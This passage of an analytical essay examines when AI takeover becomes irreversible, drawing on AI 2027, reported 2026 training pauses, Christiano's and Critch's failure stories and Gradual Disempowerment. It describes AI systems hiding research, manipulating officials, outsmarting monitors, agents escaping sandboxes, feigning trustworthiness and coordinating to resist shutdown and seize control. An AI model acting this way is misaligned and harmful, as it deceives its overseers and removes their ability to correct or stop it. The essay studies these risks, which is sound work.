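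| Date | What happens | Main barrier to undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | The committee votes to keep using Agent-4, with some quick fixes | Political refusal |
| November 2027 | Agent-4 turns itself into Agent-5, and the president turns down a pause treaty with China | Political refusal, which Agent-5 encourages |
| December 2027 | Senior officials talk to Agent-5 for hours a day and give it more autonomy | Political refusal, with the first signs of dependence |
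| Mid-2028 | Agent-5 controls OpenBrain's computing power and is transforming the economy | Prohibitive cost, because people depend on it |
| Late 2028 | AI-run factories make a million robots a month, and the armed forces rely on Agent-5 | Prohibitive cost, giving way to a blocked reversal |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs arrange for a joint successor, Consensus-1, to replace them both | Blocked reversal |
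| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors | Physical irreversibility |

In December 2027, people could still switch Agent-5 off without anyone dying. Officials would hate to lose it, and Kokotajlo and colleagues write that its loss will soon feel like working without a laptop combined with losing a best friend. Agent-5 considers a coup but decides against it because humans could probably still "pull the plug". According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, humans still have more physical power, including nuclear weapons, and might stop Agent-5 permanently or delay it for a long time. Agent-5 can wait, so it makes itself useful instead.

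By the middle of 2028, Agent-5 has taken over many people's jobs and is managing the economic transition for the government. Switching it off would therefore do more harm than a shutdown would have done earlier, because it would disrupt incomes and public services. How severe the disruption would be is unclear, because no character seriously tries to shut Agent-5 down.

Dependence also gives Agent-5 the means to win a fight. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying AI weapons, while DeepCent's AI makes the same argument to Beijing about the United States. Both governments respond by letting AI run new factories and by taking humans out of military decisions. The two AIs have secretly agreed to support each other against people. By 2029 everyone knows that humans would lose a war with the machines. Most people wouldn't fight one anyway, because the AIs have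 captured their political institutions. The refusal to shut the AIs down therefore continues, although it no longer affects who would win.

Consensus-1 then waits until it is very sure of winning. It kills people in 2030 because the land set aside for its factories is full and people are in the way. They had lost the power to stop it at least several months earlier.

It is harder to say when the reversal becomes blocked. Kokotajlo and colleagues call December 2027 "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. People could still have shut the AI down that month, and robot production was about a year away from reaching a million a month. An order to bomb OpenBrain's data centres in February 2028 might well have worked. But the officials who could have given that order were taking advice from Agent-5, which by mid-2028 had done the equivalent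 of a century of thinking in six months. December is best understood as a point of no return in Kokotajlo's sense, when people could still have acted but almost certainly wouldn't.

### Why the majority votes to continue

The committee mainly fears that DeepCent will overtake OpenBrain. OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so even a short delay seems to sacrifice a lot of progress. Opponents of a slowdown say that America could keep its lead only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a treaty at the last minute. They consider both extreme and unlikely.

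In AI 2027, a treaty is more likely than the Oversight Committee thinks. China has already approached American diplomats about arms control, and in October it joins other countries in demanding a pause. By November China is three months behind, its leader is frightened by evidence of misalignment, and it offers unprecedented concessions. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why America should stop when it is winning, and he agrees. Fear of losing to China can explain the October vote, but by November the prospect of beating it matters more.

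Agent-5 offers other benefits that discourage a shutdown: profitable products, better power plants and untraceable cyberattacks on China. OpenBrain already relies heavily on its AI before the vote. The safety researchers tell the committee that the whole project depends on Agent-4, which even runs the company's cybersecurity.

The evidence is also ambiguous, because each anomaly could be an ordinary quirk and the probes are known for false alarms. Some at OpenBrain add that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm while Agent-3 monitors it in a secure data centre.

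Doubt alone doesn't justify carrying on, though. Suppose a committee member counts the loss of America's lead as 1 unit of harm and an AI takeover as 100, and thinks there is a 20% chance that Agent-4 is misaligned and would take over. If stopping would certainly prevent the takeover, it avoids an expected 0.2 × 100 = 20 units of harm and causes 1. Now suppose she thinks DeepCent would soon build an equally dangerous AI, so stopping Agent-4 has only a 4% chance of preventing a takeover that would otherwise happen. Stopping then avoids an expected 0.2 × 0.04 × 100 = 0.8 units, which is less than the 1 unit it causes, so she should vote to continue.

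These numbers are invented, but they show that a careful defender of the majority would have to argue that stopping unilaterally achieves almost nothing. That is a much stronger claim than saying the evidence is uncertain, and it becomes hard to maintain once the rival offers to stop too, provided each side can check on the other.

### What the slowdown costs

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain settles the doubt about Agent-4 within about a month. The committee keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the memory that all its copies share, so they have to message one another in English, which weaker models can read. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask them all the same questions about its research. The copies can't agree on a story, so they contradict one another, and OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 has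 been hiding discoveries that could have helped people control it. OpenBrain then shuts it down. According to a footnote, this evidence would be "far more than enough" for most people, but the company's leaders needed all of it.

In *AI 2027*, the replacement, Safer-1, speeds up AI research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4, and OpenBrain has lost its lead by December. The president makes up for this by closing the AI projects of five other American companies and selling most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's total from 20% to 50%. DeepCent has about 10%. America can tolerate the slowdown largely because it has so many more chips. A company whose rival had as many chips would lack this advantage.

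The two countries don't stop together either. Both have been working on ways to verify a deal, such as monitoring devices attached to chips, but neither fully trusts the checks or wants to appear to give in, so they reach no agreement and keep racing. By April 2028 OpenBrain has a superintelligence. Some of its safety researchers beg for more time but don't get it. People survive because a new training method happens to work. Even then, real power rests with the small group that directs the AI. The October vote allows time to fix the AI's goals but does little to preserve people's ability to switch off later systems.

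The slowdown ending also assumes that Agent-4 gives in, which is a large assumption about a system that runs the company's cybersecurity and outsmarts its monitors. The assumption could hold if the committee decided in secret and locked the memory before Agent-4 could react, or if Agent-4 were much better at AI research than at office politics. Otherwise, the reversal might already be blocked in October, and the vote would matter less than it seems. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), a later scenario that starts from *AI 2027*, lists the shutdown of Agent-4 as a point where it departs from the original.

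### Whether a refusal can be irreversible

The committee could reverse its decision the day after the race vote. Agent-4 would still be in OpenBrain's data centres, with no successor and no robots, so nothing irreversible would have happened in the ordinary sense of the word. Similarly, a patient who refuses an operation can change his mind until the disease has spread too far, and the spread makes his loss irreversible. Calling the vote itself irreversible would excuse the committee by implying that it had no choice.

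But the safety team can't call another vote. For them, the decision is final unless someone else changes it, and the scenario leaves them hoping for the best. An outsider might also call the refusal irreversible if nothing that is going to happen will change the committee's mind. This becomes close to true in November. The members are still free to vote, but Agent-5, which is working against them, controls what they know. It knows what sort of evidence would make them stop, and it makes sure that none appears.

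The first answer seems right for October and the second for the weeks after Agent-5 starts work. From then on, the refusal is partly a blocked reversal, because the AI is working to maintain it. In October, better arguments or two braver committee members would have been enough to change the decision, but by December the committee would have needed information that Agent-5 hadn't handled and a reason to look for it.

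### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, which partly tests whether companies would really refuse to stop. The first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, on the latest models it meant to deploy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller runs continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra*. The company said that its stricter security had caused significant costs and delays, and that monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covered. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company also moved resources into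 safety work.

OpenAI paused training for the second time on September 20, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training on October 1. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research described further weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but that the two organisations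 had not verified the fixes.

In September, Reuters cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving a release is a weaker step than the one OpenBrain's safety team wanted, because a company can still use an unreleased model for research.

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, said in August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. On November 30 it went further and delayed pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The delay will last at least six weeks, and Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to help improve later ones.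 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*).

These cases suggest that a leading company could be willing to stop. In *AI 2027* a month of restrictions is enough to expose Agent-4, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted interruptions of roughly that length with rivals close behind. But OpenAI had much clearer evidence than OpenBrain's committee, since its agents had already broken into another company. Anthropic's delay is a closer parallel in that it acted without an incident, but it was delaying a model that didn't exist yet. OpenBrain would have had to give up the system that was doing most of its research and then work for months with a weaker one.

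The delay is also partial, because smaller research projects continue at Anthropic and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic could afford the delay, having raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing on November 19. Dozens of its engineers have moved from improving the models to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following them.

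There is much less evidence that rivals would stop together. When several companies appeared to slow down in August, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared this to the yellow flag in a motor race, when no driver may overtake, but noted that the companies had no formal agreement not to overtake each other. OpenAI said that its September pause hurt its competitive position. In an essay published hours after Anthropic's announcement in November, its leaders asked for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't fall behind. They also proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Amodei argued that only a law could bind every company.

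The US government has shown little interest in a general slowdown. CBS News and the Associated Press reported in September that President Trump had said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and had vowed never to "stifle" AI. His position resembles that of the president in the race ending, although Trump was rejecting limits on a whole industry and the fictional president had been warned about one particular system. The White House was planning to vet the most advanced models before their wide release, as Siegler noted in August, but this wouldn't necessarily affect a model that a company uses only internally.

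An agreement would also have to include China, and the 2026 pauses described here were all decisions by American companies about their own models. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) covered a report that called for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Kokotajlo's team has since imagined such a deal in *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Rodriguez and Cox describe as the team's account of what should happen instead of a race.

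Nobody has yet tested how a company would behave if a pause lasted long enough for a competitor to overtake it. Amodei says Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. But Semafor reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it doesn't promise to pause.

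## Automated economies in Christiano's and Critch's stories

In *AI 2027*, ten committee members decide whether to keep using one AI system. In two older stories, people instead hand over the economy to many AI systems through a series of individually sensible business decisions, and later find that they can't take it back. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published the first, *What failure looks like*, in March 2019. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, published the second, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, two years later.

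Christiano wrote that none of his concerns were novel, and Critch credited the blogger Scott Alexander with describing in 2016 an "ascended economy" of companies without humans. But their stories are early accounts of an automated economy that are detailed enough to show when the changes can no longer be undone.

### Systems that obey until it stops paying

In the first part of Christiano's post, AI becomes very good at achieving goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or few reported crimes, and society drifts away from what people actually wanted. The second part adds AI systems that seek influence for its own sake.

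Developers train AI by trying huge numbers of variations and keeping those that score well. An influence-seeking system would score well too, because doing a task well is a good way to get more influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would give a system reason to seek influence, which suggests that training could produce them often. But training changes systems gradually, so developers might arrive at one that does roughly the right thing before any system is sophisticated enough to fake doing so.

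Influence-seeking systems are hard to remove once they exist. If companies give more work to systems that seem trustworthy, seeming trustworthy becomes the best way to gain influence. Once people can no longer tell when a system is only pretending, they need other AI to do the screening, and that AI may seek influence too. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano added that AI systems may know far more about their fields than any human, and that AI may also take over the work of understanding a field well enough to deploy AI in it.

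For a long time the systems are useful, earning money for their owners and giving reasonable policy advice. Now and then one fails openly, as when an automated company absconds with the money, or a police system seizes resources and resists when officials try to shut it down. People know about the danger in general but can't tell how large it is, and reducing it may be expensive. Christiano points out that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would frighten them into doing more.

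At this stage, nearly all the systems still do their jobs, and only the cost stops their owners from replacing them.

Eventually society reaches the point where it "could not recover from a correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems stop doing what people intended at about the same time. Each influence-seeking system has behaved well because people would otherwise shut it down and carry on without it. Once a general breakdown would leave people unable to do that, these systems all have the same reason to stop behaving well, so they can fail together without coordinating.

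The change from obedience to rebellion could be sudden. Suppose, using invented numbers, that obedience is worth 10 units to an influence-seeking system, while rebellion is worth 30 if society fails to recover and nothing if it does. Rebellion is then the better choice only when the chance that society fails to recover is above one in three, so all the systems obey at 20% and rebel at 40%. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack could raise the chance that much in a day, and Christiano expects the break to come during a crisis of this kind. The first failures make the crisis worse, which pushes other systems into conditions they never met in training, and frightened people make mistakes of their own. The influence-seeking systems remain afterwards, and Christiano thinks people can "probably not get rid of" them.

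Reversal therefore goes almost overnight from being prohibitively costly to being blocked, although the machines are the same. If hospitals and power companies could manage without AI for a few months, people would be more likely to recover from a breakdown, and the AI systems would have less reason to start one. Christiano doubts that people could withstand such a breakdown without a large effort to reduce their dependence on AI, which might be very expensive. They would have to pay for that effort while everything still seemed to be working.

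### Whether AI systems fail together

Many businesses rent their AI from the same few suppliers, so their systems could fail together, leaving people with fewer working systems to rely on during repairs. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which considers how insurers could cover AI agents, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%, so a flaw in one company's models could quickly reach every application built on them. It also warns that many businesses' risks could change at once if a supplier abruptly withdrew a widely used model. Switching off a dangerous model could therefore also make many businesses' systems fail at the same time.

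Ordinary precautions are less effective against a fault that AI agents share. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on the same model can all fail on the same inputs, so a second agent may miss the first one's mistake. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses mathematical models with illustrative numbers to argue that backups and reversible actions reduce the risks specific to each agent but not the risk they share. A bank that can cancel one agent's bad payment might be overwhelmed if every agent made the same bad payment in the same minute. Financial regulators have tools against failures that spread through the whole system, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that these tools focus on human failure, not on interactions among AI agents.

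Buying AI from several companies may help less than one would hope. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades that the gap between the price and the asset's true value could explain, then compared what was left. These remainders were more alike in more capable models, and it made no significant difference whether two models came from the same company. The consequence for a large group of traders follows from a standard formula:

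variance of the group's average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of one model's remainder, ρ is the average correlation between models, and N is the number of models. Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of about 0.021 for a single model and 0.010 for the second term, so even an unlimited number of such traders would remove only about half the variance.

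They then simulated a market in which language models, given an estimate of the asset's true value, traded alongside participants who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, the models brought the price closer to the true value. When every model read the same false commentary claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high, a market made up entirely of models had five to seven times the pricing error of one with only random traders. Part of this effect may come from the models simply following instructions, since the commentary included an instruction to trade on a lower estimate. The simulation was also limited to one asset. The Flash Crash of 2010, a real case of correlated behaviour, erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, but only briefly, so a correlated failure isn't necessarily irreversible.

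Language models also seem to be good at acting alike on purpose. In the experiments reported in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), they did much better than people at games that rewarded players for choosing the same action, and much worse at games that rewarded choosing different ones. Systems like these might need little communication to rebel at the same moment. These studies make it more believable that many systems could fail together, but none of them tested whether AI systems seek influence or resist replacement, and they leave open whether people could switch the systems off after such a failure.

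### The production web

Critch's story, which doesn't require a system that secretly wants power, begins when technology companies sell AI assistants for managers, who soon let the software run their staff directly. Companies that don't automate fall behind, so nearly all companies automate, and some replace even their chief executives. The most automated companies can negotiate faster than the rest and begin to trade with one another. Eventually a group of companies in materials, property, construction, utilities and robotic manufacturing, which Critch calls the "production web", can operate without buying anything from outside the group. Within a few years most of their human workers have left with generous retirement packages.

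The companies are hard to oppose because they sell people a wealth of goods at very low prices. Regulators can't trace the companies' money, because the companies have stopped using banks and switched to digital currencies. Legal cases are also hard to bring, since competition law depends mainly on whether consumers are worse off. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or only appeasing them.

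By the time everyone is certain that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, their facilities are "so pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined with our basic needs" that nobody can stop them. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which machines don't need, until humans die out.

That description of the facilities includes two barriers to reversal. The harm to people who depend on the facilities would be prohibitive, and strong defences block any attempt. In his first version, Critch doesn't explain when or why the companies built the defences. In a later version, which gives more detail on the harm, some people ask their governments to shut the production web down. The governments see no way to do it without a civil war against the companies and the people who need them to survive, so much of the resistance would come from humans.

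Earlier in the same version, people lose a much easier chance to turn back. Governments demand detailed reports from the companies, but some countries adopt looser rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or fall behind. Similarly, in Christiano's post, states that slow down soon fall behind economically and militarily. At this point a country could probably still close its automated companies without a war, but it holds back because other countries would keep theirs.

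Critch compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep walking, and the straggler catches up. People at the front and back can change places without changing where the group ends up. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, because the result hardly depends on who carries out which step. In one version of his story, AI replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first, but competition leads to the same ending. Shutting down a single company would achieve little, because its competitors would take its customers.

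Critch and Stuart Russell retold the story in *TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, as an example of harm for which no one is primarily responsible. Its automated economy appears to be the one Stix and colleagues used when they estimated the costs of its two endings.

### Why neither of two countries withdraws alone

An example with invented numbers shows how two countries may fail to withdraw from automation even when both could afford to. Countries A and B each have an automated economy worth 10 units a year, which would fall to 8 if the country went back to companies run by humans. Each country's automated companies also do 3 units of expected harm to both countries, because a loss of control in one would spread to the other. A country that withdraws alone loses 3 units of trade and military advantage to its rival.

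If both keep their automated economies, each gets 10 − 3 − 3 = 4. If both withdraw, each gets 8. If only A withdraws, it gets 8 − 3 − 3 = 2, while B gets 10 − 3 + 3 = 10.

| | B withdraws | B keeps automation |
|---|---|---|
| A withdraws | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| A keeps automation | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Whatever B does, A gets 2 units more by keeping its automated economy, and the same is true of B. Both therefore keep theirs and get 4 units each, although each would get 8 if both withdrew. Competition causes this outcome. If withdrawing didn't also pass 3 units to the rival, A would withdraw even if B didn't, because it would lose 2 units of output but avoid 3 units of harm.

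The barrier is political refusal, specifically a failure to agree. A promise to withdraw isn't enough, since each country gains by breaking it. A penalty of more than 2 units for keeping automation would change both decisions, but if inspectors caught only half of the cheating, the penalty would have to be above 4. Countries that expect to deal with each other for many years have another reason to keep their word, because a country that cheats gains 2 units once, then gets 4 a year instead of 8 if its rival goes back to automation. That reason disappears if a single year's lead could decide the contest permanently, as the committee in *AI 2027* feared.

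If countries delay, a different barrier can replace this refusal. As a society becomes more dependent on automation, it loses more by withdrawing. Once that loss exceeds 6 units, instead of the original 2, each country would get less than 4 by withdrawing, even if they withdrew together. The loss is then prohibitive, and an agreement would no longer help.

### The pressure on companies to automate

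Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, found the same trap in a model of companies that replace workers with AI. Each company saves on wages, but the workers who lose their incomes buy less from every company. In an invented example, ten competing companies can each save $30,000 by replacing one worker. Each replacement reduces total demand by $40,000, but the company responsible bears only a tenth of that loss, $4,000, so it gains $26,000. If all ten companies replace a worker, each saves $30,000 but loses $40,000 in sales. A company without competitors would bear the whole loss itself, so it would keep the worker.

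In the model, companies automate too much even when they foresee all this, and an agreement they can't enforce doesn't stop them. A tax on profits or a universal basic income doesn't stop them either, because neither changes what a company gains from replacing one more worker. A tax on each automated task does work, and in the example it would be $36,000, the part of the lost demand that falls on the other nine companies.

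The result depends on displaced workers not finding equally well-paid jobs. If they found better ones, companies would automate too little. The harm in the model is lost sales, which is much less serious than a loss of control. The model is most useful for Critch's story because it shows that a government could get companies within its borders out of the trap, but two rival countries have no government above them to impose the tax.

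Companies seem to expect their competitors to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. This doesn't show that Block would have preferred an agreement under which all companies kept their staff.

AI systems might also decide how fast to race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) used a game in which two companies develop AI over several rounds. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5, but unsafe choices add to the risk that the company loses all its winnings at the end. Frontier language models followed more extreme strategies than people, whose choices varied more. If many companies left such decisions to similar models, they might all hold back or all race. The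 game is gentler than Critch's story, because each company bears the risk of its own unsafe choices.

### Owners and governments with power over the companies

Christiano criticized Critch's story, asking why the companies would stop serving the shareholders who legally own them. An AI that did what a company's owners wanted could compete as hard as any other and still give the proceeds to people. It would also warn the board about the approaching disaster and work to secure food and water when they ran short. An AI that did none of this would be misaligned in the usual sense, so the problem would be the AI's goals more than competition.

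Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition reduces it. In his example, a company's board at first meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to go ahead without the meetings, while wishing that other boards would stop doing the same. Christiano answered that a system that keeps its owners happy for now while drifting away from what they want is a textbook case of misalignment.

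They also disagreed about how much companies would lose by looking after people. Christiano thought they would lose very little. He estimated that if the average investor saved 99% of their income and another saved 95%, the second investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the fall is nearer a third, which helps his case. Critch accepted that the long-run cost was tiny but worried that in the early years ruthless companies might gain small advantages that never seemed worth regulating but added up.

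Carl Shulman, another researcher, objected in 2021 that governments would step in. The United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China then produced more than $54 trillion of the world's $130 trillion in output, and they controlled an even larger share of the AI industry. They had regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction, and had avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. They were few enough to reach an agreement, and they could slow down and still stay ahead of everyone else. In the two-country example, his objection means that the countries would find a way to enforce joint withdrawal once they understood the table.

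Shulman's argument depends on the governments' own AI advisers telling them the truth about the danger. He thought the United States and China probably wouldn't knowingly take enormous risks, but he allowed that they might. He also said the balance could change if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers. Critch was less confident. He estimated a 10% or greater chance this century that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power.

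Shulman's objection is strong for the early part of Critch's story, when officials could still withdraw a company's licence or cut off its electricity. It is weaker later on, because legal power depends on somebody carrying out the orders. Christiano describes a version of his own story without any visible catastrophe, in which AI has taken over much of the work of the police, the civil service and the army. One day the generals give an order and nothing happens, and they can only try to respond through the same machines.

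## Dependence on AI and gradual disempowerment

In Christiano's version without a visible catastrophe, the generals give an order one day and nothing happens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how a society could reach that point even if AI improves slowly and no AI system seeks power. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed people, and that this need fades as AI replaces human work. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose their influence over these institutions permanently, and they think human extinction could follow.

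### Why institutions have served people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or give to a cause. They also have influence because institutions need them. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind matters more and is easier to overlook, because nobody has seen an economy or a state without it.

In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending, and for over a century about 60% of national income has gone to workers. People usually have money to spend because somebody pays for their work. If AI did that work more cheaply, they would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to produce what they want.

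States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments that live on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens, and *Gradual Disempowerment* expects taxes on AI profits to have a similar effect. Cultures need people to pass them on, so ideologies that ruined their believers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that create and spread ideas could remove this limit on how harmful an idea can become. *Gradual Disempowerment* gives a small early example in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. People did most of the spreading, though, so the example is better evidence that ideas can pass through machines than that they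 can survive without people.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, they can't afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces a similar path from job displacement to people being unable to meet their basic needs.

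One remedy is for the state to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought this might support people "in high style", perhaps for a long while. Kulveit and colleagues object that citizens who once supported the government would now live on its payments, so they would depend on its goodwill just as it stopped needing their support.

### Where the loss is supposed to become permanent

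*Gradual Disempowerment* calls the loss of influence "effectively irreversible" in its abstract and "global and permanent" in its summary. Its conclusion more cautiously describes "potentially" reaching a position from which people can't recover. The paper doesn't identify a step at which recovery becomes impossible, but it gives several reasons to expect one.

Cruel or incompetent systems have relied on people, so they eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. But an economy run by AI could carry on while its human population starved.

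Governments have so far needed human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or stand aside during a revolt. A government with automated forces wouldn't have to worry about this, and with good enough surveillance it might stop a protest before it began.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also questions whether a healthy institution could rescue a failing one. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, so people who lose economic power can lose political power too.

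The argument about soldiers and police is the most useful for finding a point of no return, because people could observe a government becoming able to stay in power without human help. The other two arguments are weaker. A regime that no longer collapses from neglecting its people might still fall for some other reason. The links between institutions also work in both directions, since companies can lobby governments and voters can tax companies. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that these links are "agnostic to human values".

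### The rising cost of the off switch

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a shorter account that puts more weight on the harm switching AI off would do. In this account, competition pushes companies to let AI guide their decisions, and business then moves too fast for people to manage without still more AI. Under the heading "Irreversible Entanglement", the paper describes a stage at which essential services can't run without AI and people have forgotten how to run them. Switching AI off would do more and more harm, because people would lose their livelihoods. The paper compares this to power grids, which nobody can shut down without immense harm. Armed forces face a similar problem, because a country that removed AI from its military would be weaker than its rivals.

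The skills might disappear even sooner. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people have little reason to train for work they expect AI to take over, so people could stop entering a profession before AI can do its work.

The argument is at least a generation old. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which Joy had found in a book by Ray Kurzweil. The passage claimed that people would let machines make more decisions because the machines decided better, until the decisions became too complex for humans. People would then depend on the machines so much that switching them off "would amount to suicide", even though they had never handed over power on purpose or had it seized from them. Joy thought Kaczynski criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, repeats the quotation.

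*Darwin Turing Dawkins* (2024) claims that if all the world's computers went off right now, the reader would probably be dead within a month, and the neighbours would be unable to help. This is a guess about all computers, including those that control water pumps and supermarket tills. If only the large AI models were switched off today, nearly all of those computers would keep running.

Saying that switching off AI would have an "immense cost" is very different from calling it "suicide". People can decide that immense losses are worth accepting, but if switching off AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to benefit.

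### Whether a finite price can stop people

Suppose a worldwide shutdown of AI would cost $10 trillion, a little under a tenth of the world's yearly output. Suppose also that it would certainly prevent a permanent loss of $550 trillion, the mark above which Apollo's study placed the worst outcomes. If *p* is the probability of the loss without a shutdown, paying is worthwhile when

*p* × 550 > 10, or *p* > 10/550 ≈ 1.8%.

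A shutdown is therefore worth its price if the chance of permanent disempowerment is at least about 2%. That threshold rises to about 7% if the shutdown has a one in four chance of working, or to about 9% if it is certain to work but permanent disempowerment is a fifth as bad as the $550 trillion figure implies. Many people who worry about AI takeover think the risk is higher than that, so the price alone doesn't explain why they expect humanity not to pay it.

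A government might carry on because it doubts the danger. If it put the risk at 1%, it would expect to lose $5.5 trillion by carrying on and $10 trillion by shutting down, so carrying on would be the right choice by its own estimates. Gradual disempowerment might also give people little reason to worry. *Gradual Disempowerment* presents a simplified model in which wages rise for much of the transition and then collapse shortly before automation is complete, so workers who judged the danger by their pay would be reassured for years.

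Delay could explain it too. Suppose a shutdown costs $10 trillion in the first year and the price doubles every year, while the chance of permanent loss stays at 10%, so the expected loss stays at $55 trillion. A shutdown is worth paying for in the first three years, when it costs $10 trillion, $20 trillion and $40 trillion, but not in the fourth, when it costs $80 trillion. A minister who said that next year would be soon enough would be right in the first and second years but wrong in the third, and she might have no warning that this had changed.

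Even with the cost rising this steeply, people who were certain of the loss would have time to act. For them, a shutdown would be worth it through the sixth year, when it would cost $320 trillion. In the seventh year it would cost $640 trillion, more than the loss it would prevent. A shutdown could cost that much only if it did about as much harm as the catastrophe.

The remaining explanation is that those who would pay for a shutdown would get only a small part of the benefit. A country with 4% of the world's population and much of its AI industry might bear half the cost of a shutdown, or $5 trillion, but count only its own people's share of the loss, $22 trillion. It would refuse unless it put the chance of the loss above 23%, although a 2% chance is enough to justify a shutdown for the world as a whole. An AI company would count an even smaller share of the loss. Many of the people who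 would suffer from a permanent loss also haven't been born yet, so they can't vote for a shutdown or help to pay for one.

Kulveit and colleagues describe limits on AI as mostly "stopgaps", because they expect two problems to weaken them. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. And if only some countries adopt the rule, the most powerful economies may end up in the countries whose people have the least influence.

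In all three cases political refusal prevents recovery, and the refusal is more likely to last if recovery requires a greater sacrifice. Anyone who calls the loss irreversible because of that sacrifice also has to explain why the disbelief, the delay or the conflict of interest would never end.

### When switching off would kill people

The calculation changes if a shutdown would cause mass death. Suppose it would kill one billion of the world's eight billion people, and the alternative is a risk of extinction. Counting only the lives of people now alive, the shutdown is worthwhile if the risk is above one in eight. Many people would require a much higher risk before accepting a shutdown, because it would certainly kill a billion people and extinction might not happen.

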